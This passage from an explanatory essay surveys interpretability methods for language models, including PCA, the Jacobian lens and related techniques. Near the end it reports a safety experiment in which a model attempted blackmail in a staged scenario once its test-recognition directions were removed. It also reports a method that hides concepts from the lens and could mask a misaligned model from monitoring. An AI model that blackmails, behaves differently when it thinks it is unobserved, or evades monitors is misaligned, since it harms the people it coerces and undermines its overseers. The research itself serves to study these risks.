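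Multiplying the wave by the covariance matrix therefore only rescales it, so the wave is a principal component. The scaling factor is the variance along that component, and for smooth data it is largest for slow waves. PCA of smooth data thus produces slow sine and cosine waves, whatever process generated the data. Even a high-dimensional random walk traces half a cosine wave along its first component, which has about 61 per cent of the variance, and a full cosine wave along its second, which has about 15 per cent.

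Shinn called such patterns phantom oscillations. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that PCA's simple patterns can mislead, because PCA optimises a statistical property that may have little to do with the most intuitive explanation. So the waves in GPT2-small's positional directions don't alone prove that the model uses a periodic code for position.

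Finally, the variance a feature explains depends on how the network learned it as well as how much the network uses it. The easy feature dominated the variance in Lampinen and colleagues' network partly because networks learn easy features first. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature until it had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

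The hard feature also tends to spread over more directions. A network can compute a nonlinear function such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on" through several intermediate patterns that no linear map converts into one another. If it uses several at once, each accounts for part of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, and also found that features more common in the data accounted for more variance. A principal component can therefore rank low because its feature is rare or complicated, even if the network depends on it.

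### Carefully chosen inputs

Researchers can avoid some of these distortions by averaging out unrelated variation before running PCA. Suppose that the character a model is playing shifts its activations along one direction with variance 1, while topic, grammar and everything else add independent variation along another direction with variance 100. PCA on individual responses ranks the unrelated direction first. Averaging 1,000 responses for each character before running PCA reduces the unrelated variance to 0.1, so the character direction comes first.

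Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this for three language models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model to play 275 characters, including a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, using five versions of the instructions for each character and the same 240 questions throughout. A language model checked whether the responses were in character. The researchers then averaged the activations over suitable responses, separately for full and partial role-play of each character, which gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

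The first component had fantastical characters at one end and roles like evaluator and consultant at the other. Lu and colleagues guessed that it measured closeness to the helpful assistant that each model plays by default. They tested this using the default assistant's average activation, which they had not included in the PCA. On the first component, this activation was 3 per cent of the way in from one end of the range spanned by the characters. On the other nine leading components, it was at least 27 per cent from either end.

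Lu and colleagues also tested whether the direction influences behaviour. In most of these experiments, they replaced the first component with a contrast vector, the default assistant's average activation minus the average for characters the models had fully adopted. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The contrast vector worked as well as the first component in these interventions. They recommend using the contrast vector for other models because the first component is not guaranteed to be the assistant direction.

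The two directions are similar but not identical. In the middle layer of each model, the cosine of the angle between them was above 0.71, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Here PCA was useful for forming a hypothesis, but a simple comparison of labelled groups gave a more dependable direction.

Later components were less clear. In two models, the second component seemed to run from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but in the third model it ran from informal to systematic roles. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels for the third component. The first component was much more consistent, and the characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between models. This agreement doesn't prove that the component is important. Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features dominate comparisons between networks, so networks that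 compute different things can still look alike.

Emotions show a similar pattern. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged the model's activations over each set. The first principal component of these averages explained 26 per cent of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, it had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of pleasantness, or valence. The second component explained 15 per cent of the variance and had a correlation of 0.66 with ratings of arousal, the intensity of an emotion. In some layers, arousal was spread over the second and third components.

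Other studies agree more about valence than about arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the first component and valence in one layer, with arousal spread across later components, but the ratings came from the model itself. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 with human valence ratings across 21 combinations of model and data source, with individual values ranging from 0.47 to 0.98. Each correlation used only six emotions, so a high value is weaker evidence than it would be with more emotions.

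The evidence for what these components mean is mainly their correlation with ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that emotion directions affect behaviour, but they steered the model with vectors for single emotions, not with the principal components. The correlations may also reflect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reproduces several of the decoding results with averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Removing all comments that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the scores by only about one point, because sad texts differ from happy ones in many other words.

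Sofroniew and colleagues anticipated this for the principal components, found the result unsurprising, and treated it as a sanity check. Their best evidence against a pure vocabulary explanation comes from a different experiment, in which changing only the dose in a sentence about taking a painkiller changed how the emotion vectors responded. This is stronger evidence for the individual vectors than for the principal components computed from them.

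PCA can pick up unrelated variation even on chosen inputs. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes ten components meant to capture sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The researchers multiplied each component by the model's output matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. The tokens on one side of the components included analytical words such as "rationale", while those on the other included both words of agreement such as "indeed" and unrelated programming terms such as "MockMvc".

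One way around this is to use labels to choose the component. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ran PCA on sentences in two languages, kept the top 150 components, and selected the one along which the languages differed most, regardless of its variance rank among the 150.

### Why people still use PCA

PCA needs much less compute and storage than its main competitor, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Liu and Han note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required roughly 20 pebibytes of stored activations. PCA needs one covariance matrix per layer and a standard decomposition of it. It has no sparsity penalty to tune and no random starting point, and it cannot fail to converge as ICA often did. Two people who run it on the same activations get the same components, apart from their signs, unless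 some variances are equal.

PCA is also useful when its components don't need to be interpreted. Sofroniew and colleagues ran PCA on emotionally neutral text and took the top components that together explained half of the variance. They treated these components as background and removed them from their emotion vectors, which reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token. PCA on the emotion vectors themselves, by contrast, recovered valence and arousal.

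## Do Jacobians give interpretable directions in large language models by other routes?

Averaging many responses before running PCA helped bring out nameable directions. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It averages Jacobians instead of responses, and uses ordinary text to find readable directions in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens gives a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

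### From an average Jacobian to a list of words

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and at every later position $t'$. The lens averages all these effects into one square matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{t \le t'} ,$$

where $L$ is the final layer and the angle brackets stand for the average over passages and pairs of positions.

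Gurnee and colleagues averaged across 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, they stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

A language model turns its final activation into a score for every token by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The lens does the same with $J_\ell h_\ell$, which estimates what the intermediate activation contributes to the final layer:

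$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the model's usual final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a ranked list of words. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ silently. The lens listed "nine" partway through the network and "seven" in later layers, though the model wrote neither.

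Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ belongs to one token. If $w_q$ is the unembedding vector for token $q$, the corresponding row is

$$v_q = J_\ell^\top w_q ,$$

and the token's score is the inner product of $v_q$ and $h_\ell$, apart from the rescaling. These rows are the J-lens vectors. A vocabulary is much larger than a residual stream is wide (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its small version has 768 dimensions), so the J-lens vectors form an overcomplete set and not a basis.

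Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a combination of a few of these vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space, and the point in it nearest to an activation is that activation's J-space component. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers. They explained at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

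### How the lens differs from LIB

Both methods start from the same derivatives, but they do almost everything else differently.

| | LIB | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| What it averages | $J^\top J$ (squared effects) | $J$ (signed effects) |
| Target of the derivatives | Next layer | Final or second-to-last layer |
| Scale of the activations | Whitened with PCA | Unchanged |
| Directions | Right singular vectors | One row per vocabulary token |
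| Number of directions | At most the layer's width | Size of the vocabulary |
| Source of the names | People reading examples | The vocabulary |
| Goal | A full account of the computation | A readable list of concepts |

To see what the averaging does, suppose that both methods use the same target layer and unscaled activations. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context and one pair of positions, and $\bar K$ its average. For any direction $v$,

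$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Kv \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar K v \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (K - \bar K)v \rVert^2 .$$

LIB ranks directions by the left-hand side, while the lens uses only $\lVert \bar K v \rVert^2$. A direction that always raises an output by 1 scores 1 under both rules. A direction that raises the output by 3 in half of contexts and lowers it by 3 in the rest scores 9 under LIB's rule and 0 under the lens's. LIB should keep this direction if the goal is to account for everything the network computes, but a single word is unlikely to describe it because its effect depends entirely on context.

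The choice of target layer probably matters less. LIB's global variant gave much the same results as the standard version, though only in very small networks.

The choice of directions may matter more. LIB's axes must be uncorrelated, and there can't be more of them than dimensions, whereas the J-lens vectors for tokens such as "spider" and "ant" can overlap as much as the model's own representations do. If a model has more features than dimensions, the J-lens vectors can line up with individual features that singular vectors must mix.

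### Do the vectors do what their names suggest?

A PCA or LIB direction may have no clear meaning when inspected. Every J-lens vector comes with a token label, but it would have one even if $J_\ell$ were filled with random numbers, so the label alone doesn't show that the vector is meaningful. A sensible-looking list of words is some evidence that the lens works, but a better test is to change an activation along the vector labelled "spider" and see whether the model's answers change to fit a different animal.

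Gurnee and colleagues did this by swapping coordinates. For a source token $s$ and a target token $t$, let $V$ be the matrix with columns $v_s$ and $v_t$. They computed the activation's coordinates along these two vectors, $c = V^+ h$, and replaced the activation by

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. If the coordinates are 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", they become 1 and 5. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same.

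In the simplest experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for one outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the new item reached the top five in 88 per cent of trials. This confirms that the vectors work for more than tiny changes, but some success was to be expected because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output.

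The researchers therefore built a second vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space component, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping along it put the new item in the top five on 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent for the remainder. Even the remainder's small effect seems to have passed through the J-space, because it vanished when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values.

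These percentages come from edits that the researchers rescaled to the same size. A component with 6.5 per cent of the variance is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the direction of the J-space component matters much more than its share of the variance would suggest, but not how much the component contributes at its natural size.

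The results on reasoning are more impressive because the edited word never has to appear in the model's answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the answer for the new intermediate concept on 54 per cent of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

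Swapping the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. If the "spider" vector worked only because it contained a little of the "8" vector, both swaps should start to work at the same depth. The gap is therefore good evidence that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number of legs.

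Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the split on 90 reasoning prompts, again building each concept's vector without the lens. The J-space component accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance this time. Swapping this component produced the new answer on 61 per cent of trials, about as often as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves (60 per cent). Swapping the remainder worked on 28 per cent of trials, but on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed. Information outside the J-space can therefore redirect an answer fairly often, but seems to do so mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

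A direction is more useful if it represents the same concept in different tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 question types, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed more often when the original concept's vector was only weakly active, which may mean that the model represents some concepts along directions that the lens doesn't find.

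Other computations bypass the J-space. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Sonnet 4.5 described a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, over a wide enough band of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step reasoning to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The J-lens therefore describes a part of the computation that matters for reasoning, whereas LIB was meant to describe the whole computation.

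### What the Jacobian adds

The natural baseline for the J-lens is the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to an intermediate activation. This is equivalent to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The approximation is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the residual stream.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens on six sets of prompts whose known intermediate concepts appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered the concepts more reliably on all six. Its lead was modest on multi-step facts and word associations, but substantial on translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and typing errors. On the multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit lens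 vector.

The tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, was the best of the methods tested at predicting that output and the worst at recovering intermediate concepts. On a prompt whose answer was "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the network. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red", but its top words were uninterpretable before 58 per cent of the way through.

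*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, offers an explanation for the tuned lens's failure. A regression like the tuned lens predicts the final layer's contents from the current activation, so it includes whatever later layers usually compute from that activation. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off most of this later processing, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

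The Jacobian improves on the logit lens, but it is not the only source of the readable directions. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens useful and wrote that it captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a similar pattern in Minerva-7B, a smaller model. In the middle layers, the J-lens detected suppressed content on 25 prompts, and the logit lens detected it on 21 of those 25. The lenses disagreed on only four prompts, and if they were equally good, all four disagreements would favor the same lens about one time in eight.

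### Where the names run out

In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens produces mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know why. Early layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average Jacobian to a distant layer can't detect. Even in the middle layers, the researchers couldn't make sense of some readouts, and they didn't measure how often this happens.

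The lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names. "Blackmail" shows up only as its first fragment, "black", so a reader has to guess the rest. The list also doesn't show how concepts are related. It may contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating that the spider has eight legs.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the single-token limit with what they call the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for other words, and multiplied the difference by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, the result is essentially

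$$t_w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

A known identity connects this to the Jacobian lens. If activations $x$ follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then any smooth function $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)(x - \mu)\big].$$

Let $g$ be the probability that the next word is $w$. The left-hand side is then an average gradient, much like a J-lens vector, and the right-hand side points in the same direction as the template. So under this assumption, we can estimate an average Jacobian from the covariances that PCA uses if we also know which word comes next.

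The assumption is false for real transformers, whose activations include extreme outliers, but the templates still worked fairly well. Swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed a model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. The same swap using the J-lens vectors for the names' first fragments did not have this effect. On longer names, the template lens stayed accurate, while the J-lens lost much of its accuracy. However, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

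### Which directions survive the averaging

An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them, so it is not obvious what the lens should find. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, answer this by splitting a direction's average effect into three factors. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from one position to the position $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define

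$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert, \qquad
\rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K v\rVert}, \qquad
\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c \lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K v\rVert}.$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ is high if it stays the same from one text to another. When we multiply the three factors, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\lVert Jv \rVert$. The largest singular value of the averaged Jacobian is therefore

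$$\sigma_1(J) = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

Each later singular vector maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. A direction with an average effect of 2, a lag coherence of 0.9 and a context coherence of 0.5 scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, so it ranks below a perfectly coherent direction with an average effect of 1. LIB's pooled matrix averages squared effects, so it has no penalty for low coherence.

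None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by the averaged Jacobian can explain almost none of the variance or almost all of it. This fits the finding that the J-space explains little of the variance but strongly influences the model's output.

The formula describes singular vectors, while the J-lens uses token rows. If $J$ has right singular vectors $v_i$, output directions $u_i$ and singular values $\sigma_i$, the row for token $q$ is

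$$J^\top w_q = \sum_i \sigma_i \langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, v_i .$$

Each token's vector is thus a mixture of the singular vectors, with more weight on those whose effect is strong, consistent and points towards the token. The two sets of directions contain the same downstream information, but only the token vectors come with labels, since each corresponds to a token.

Ostrow and colleagues checked the theory on four open models by measuring the three factors on new text. The factors fell steadily from the first singular vector to later ones in every model, and the vectors were consistently more coherent than random directions. This is mainly a sanity check, since the singular vectors maximise the product of the factors on the text used to compute them.

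Principal components had surprisingly large effects on the final layer compared with random directions. In Qwen3-14B, their effects matched those of the lens's directions after the first five. But the principal components showed much less order across the three factors. High-variance directions can therefore have large downstream effects, so such effects alone may not distinguish a readable direction from an ordinary principal component.

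In the same paper, Ostrow and colleagues tested whether singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian recover known features. They trained two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated by three hidden variables, which differed in how long they tended to persist. In every training run, the singular vectors recovered the three variables in order of persistence. When the variables differed in lag coherence instead, the order was right in all but one run at one of the two layers. When they differed in context coherence, the results were noisier, and several singular vectors matched other properties of the input.

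So singular vectors can be interpretable, but these networks had a residual stream of width 128 and only a few hidden variables to track. That makes them more like the small tasks on which LIB worked than like a language model. Ostrow and colleagues did not ask people to label the singular vectors of the four open models.

Their analysis also suggests a way to find other kinds of features. Averaging the Jacobian over later positions cancels effects that change quickly from token to token. Multiplying the Jacobian at lag $\tau$ by $e^{-i\omega\tau}$ before averaging instead keeps effects that oscillate at frequency $\omega$. This worked as predicted on the toy task, and it might reveal fast-changing properties, such as syntax, in a language model.

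### Directions that the data never use

Derivatives measure how a network would respond to a small change in any direction, including changes that never occur in practice. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) shows that the J-lens depends on these hypothetical responses. Real activations occupy a small part of the activation space, and two networks can give the same outputs everywhere in that part but have different Jacobians.

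For example, suppose that half of all activations lie on the $x_1$ axis and half on the $x_2$ axis, and that the output equals $x_1$ for all of them. No real activations lie just off the $x_1$ axis, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ could be any number $c$ there without affecting the network's behaviour on real data. On the $x_2$ axis this derivative is zero, so its average over all the data is $c/2$. For a real activation on the $x_2$ axis, the lens therefore gives $c x_2/2$, although the true output is zero.

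Mackey and colleagues used this freedom to erase concepts from the lens's readout by training a small add-on to the model, without changing the model's outputs. They warn that the same method could hide a misaligned model from monitoring. Restricting the lens to the directions in which real activations vary doesn't solve the problem, because the restricted versions performed substantially worse. Some of the lens's success therefore depends on how the network responds to activations it never produces. Ordinary training may shape these responses in a helpful way, but it isn't guaranteed to.

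LIB also relies on derivatives. Its PCA step gives some protection by removing directions with almost no variance across the dataset, but this step would not help in the example above, because both coordinates vary.

### Replications and an outside review

The J-lens was easy for other researchers to try. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, announced open-source code alongside the paper. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an interactive demonstration, started with a Qwen model and soon added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Fitting a lens takes one backward pass per dimension for each passage, but Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on only ten passages beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5.

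*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reproduced several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 passages. It also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four passages and eight GPUs. That lens seemed to do reasonably well, though the review did not check it thoroughly.

The reviewer considered the swaps on multi-step prompts strong evidence that models store intermediate results in consistent directions. Another possible explanation was that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so editing the country also edits the capital. In Claude, the difference in timing between the two swaps counts against this explanation. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept on some of the prompts the reviewer examined.

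On this view, the J-lens approximates a set of directions that many parts of the model read and write, and it will miss some concepts and produce false positives. The reviewer thought these errors would matter more for editing than for reading, because an edit adds the erroneous part of the vector to the activation. They recommended the lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but were less confident about using it to confirm them.

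In one of Anthropic's safety experiments, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a staged scenario that gave it the opportunity. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The edit may have stopped the model from recognising the test, which is the natural interpretation. It may also have stopped the model from writing those words, and what a model writes affects what it does next.

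*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports similarly ambiguous results from lenses fitted to Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. These models carry information from token to token in a recurrent state instead of using attention. On Mamba-2's residual stream, the lens scored 0.475 out of 1 at recovering intermediate concepts in multi-step prompts, but only 0.058 on word associations. Combining it with a lens for the recurrent state improved recovery on at least five of the six sets of prompts in every Mamba model tested.

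Swaps changed the models' answers much less reliably than they changed Claude's. With an improved form of editing, Wang and Reid could often get a model to name the new concept when asked. But on two-step questions, the same edits often made the model output the concept instead of the answer that should follow from it. For example, if the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico as the unspoken country in a question about its language, the correct answer would be "Spanish", but a model making this error would answer "Mexico". We would expect this error from a vector that promotes a word without changing the reasoning behind it. The models are small, so they may reason less well than Claude, or they may store intermediate results in places that the edits don't reach.

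The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method failed to replicate on GPT-2, the family of models used in LIB's main language-model experiment. The method's success on large models therefore doesn't show that it would have succeeded where LIB failed.

### Other uses of Jacobians

The averaged Jacobian can also be used as a filter. Noroozi and colleagues discarded the directions it ranked lowest, which improved their simple classifiers on the 36 main tasks. The improvement changed little as they varied the number of directions kept from 768 to 1,792, out of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304.

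The discarded directions still mattered to the model, since keeping 1,536 directions preserved 95 per cent of the activation's benefit to the model's predictions at one layer and 92 per cent at a later layer. Filtering helped less when the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the filtered activations, producing small gains in some settings and none in most. The filter seems to remove some distracting variation, but it doesn't sort what remains into separate concepts.

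Another approach uses a separate Jacobian for each input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes how the derivative treats the model's nonlinear parts so that multiplying an input's Jacobian by that input reproduces the model's output. For example, if we write $y = x^2$ as $x \cdot x$ and treat one factor as a constant, the slope at $x = 3$ is 3, and $3 \times 3$ gives the correct output of 9. The ordinary derivative is 6, which would give $6 \times 3 = 18$.

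In the same way, Golden holds a transformer's attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP gates constant. The method works on models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the published version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the relative error for Qwen 3 14B is below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

The top singular vectors of these matrices often correspond to recognisable words, such as likely next tokens, so a language model's Jacobian can have readable singular vectors when it is computed at a single input. These vectors describe only that input, and a new prompt gives a new set. The altered Jacobian also no longer measures sensitivity. In the example above, its slope of 3 would predict only half of the output's response to a small change in $x$.

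The average gradient outer product, a close relative of LIB's pooled matrix, is defined for a function $g$ with a single output as

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla g(x)\, \nabla g(x)^\top\big].$$

Mallinar and colleagues found that, on modular arithmetic, this matrix contains blocks in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Matrices of this form always have sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, so for that task the leading directions match the features that a successful network uses.

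We can apply the same matrix to a chosen concept in a language model by training a function $g$ to predict from an activation whether the concept is present. The top eigenvector of $M$ is then a candidate direction for the concept, and we can try to steer the model by adding it to the activations. If $g$ is linear, with $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its gradient is $w$ everywhere and $M = ww^\top$, so the top eigenvector is the direction of $w$. A nonlinear $g$ can combine information from several directions. In both cases, we choose and label the concept before computing any gradients, whereas LIB had to find its features without labels.

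## What made the small tasks favourable?

LIB had no labels on the small tasks either, yet it found directions there that people could name. PCA did too on modular addition, which suggests that the features were easy to find. The mathematics of the task is part of the reason. For the image classifier, having only ten outputs also helped.

### Each frequency gets its own plane

In a network that has learned modular addition, the embedding of a number $x$ is approximately a sum of waves at a few frequencies:

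$$f(x) = \sum_k \big(a_k \cos\omega_k x + b_k \sin\omega_k x\big),$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are directions in the 128-dimensional residual stream. To see what PCA does with this, we need the covariances between waves. For two different frequencies $j$ and $k$,

$$\frac{1}{113}\sum_{x=0}^{112} \cos\omega_j x\,\cos\omega_k x = \frac{1}{226}\sum_{x=0}^{112}\big(\cos\omega_{j-k}x + \cos\omega_{j+k}x\big) = 0 .$$

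Each cosine on the right makes a whole number of turns as $x$ runs over all 113 values, so its positive and negative parts cancel. The same is true of two sines, or of a sine and a cosine. Only the squares survive, and they average one half. The covariance matrix is therefore

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(a_k a_k^\top + b_k b_k^\top\big).$$

Each term in this sum acts only within the plane containing $a_k$ and $b_k$. If the planes for different frequencies are perpendicular, $S$ maps each plane to itself, so each principal component lies in one plane and follows one frequency.

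PCA can't go wrong within a plane either. For any direction $v$ in the plane for frequency $k$,

$$v\cdot f(x) = (v\cdot a_k)\cos\omega_k x + (v\cdot b_k)\sin\omega_k x = R\cos(\omega_k x - \phi),$$

which is one wave at frequency $k$ with some height $R$ and shift $\phi$. Equal variances usually make PCA's axes arbitrary, but here every choice of axes within the plane gets the same label.

The planes have to be close to perpendicular, and uncorrelated waves don't guarantee that. It helps that the network has many more dimensions than it needs. Five frequencies need 10 of the embedding's 128 dimensions. After attention, each frequency can appear in waves for $x$, $y$, $x+y$ and $x-y$, for at most 40 directions in total. Even random directions would be nearly perpendicular, since the cosine of the angle between two of them in 128 dimensions is typically about 0.09.

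The cancellation is exact only over all the inputs, but Bushnaq and colleagues computed their bases from 30 per cent of them, about 3,830 sums. In a random sample of that size, two different waves would typically have a correlation of 1 or 2 per cent. This correlation does little harm unless two frequencies have almost the same variance.

### How many directions can matter

The image classifier's last step is a linear map $W$ from 60 hidden neurons (after their ReLUs) to ten outputs. $W$ has rank at most ten, so at least 50 independent directions $v$ satisfy $Wv = 0$, and moving the activation along any of them doesn't change the outputs. At most nine independent directions can affect the predicted probabilities, because raising all ten outputs equally leaves the probabilities the same.

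LIB discards the other directions because its pooled matrix $M$ also has rank at most ten at this layer, whereas PCA keeps any of them that vary. Similarly, at the input, the first weight matrix reduces 3,072 pixel values to 60 numbers, so at least 98 per cent of the independent directions in pixel space have no effect on the network, however much the photographs vary along them.

The limit of ten does not carry back through a nonlinear layer. Suppose that a network has one output,

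$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2),$$

and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each positive half the time, independently. The gradient is $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$, each on a quarter of inputs. Each single gradient picks out at most one direction, but pooling them gives

$$M = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. Both directions matter, though there is only one output. In the same way, all 60 directions in the classifier's first hidden layer could matter to its ten outputs.

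The modular addition network has 113 outputs, so its architecture does not impose such a tight limit, but training produced one anyway. The ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found among the MLP neurons account for almost the whole map from those neurons to the outputs. The remainder has less than 0.55 per cent of the map's norm.

GPT2-small has 50,257 outputs, one for each token in its vocabulary. Its output matrix can respond to all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so its shape doesn't make most directions irrelevant. A trained language model could still leave many of them unused, as the modular addition network did. But when Noroozi and colleagues discarded the lowest-ranked third of Gemma-2-2B's directions, the model's predictions got somewhat worse. By contrast, removing five-sixths of the directions in the image classifier's last hidden layer did not hurt its performance.

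### One task on every input

Every input to the modular addition network is a sum, and the network uses the same few frequencies for all of them. Every photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. The important features are therefore active on every input and always contribute to the variances and Jacobians.

The researchers could also recognise success on modular addition because they knew to look for single waves. This advantage is limited to that task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition.

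### Waves in language models

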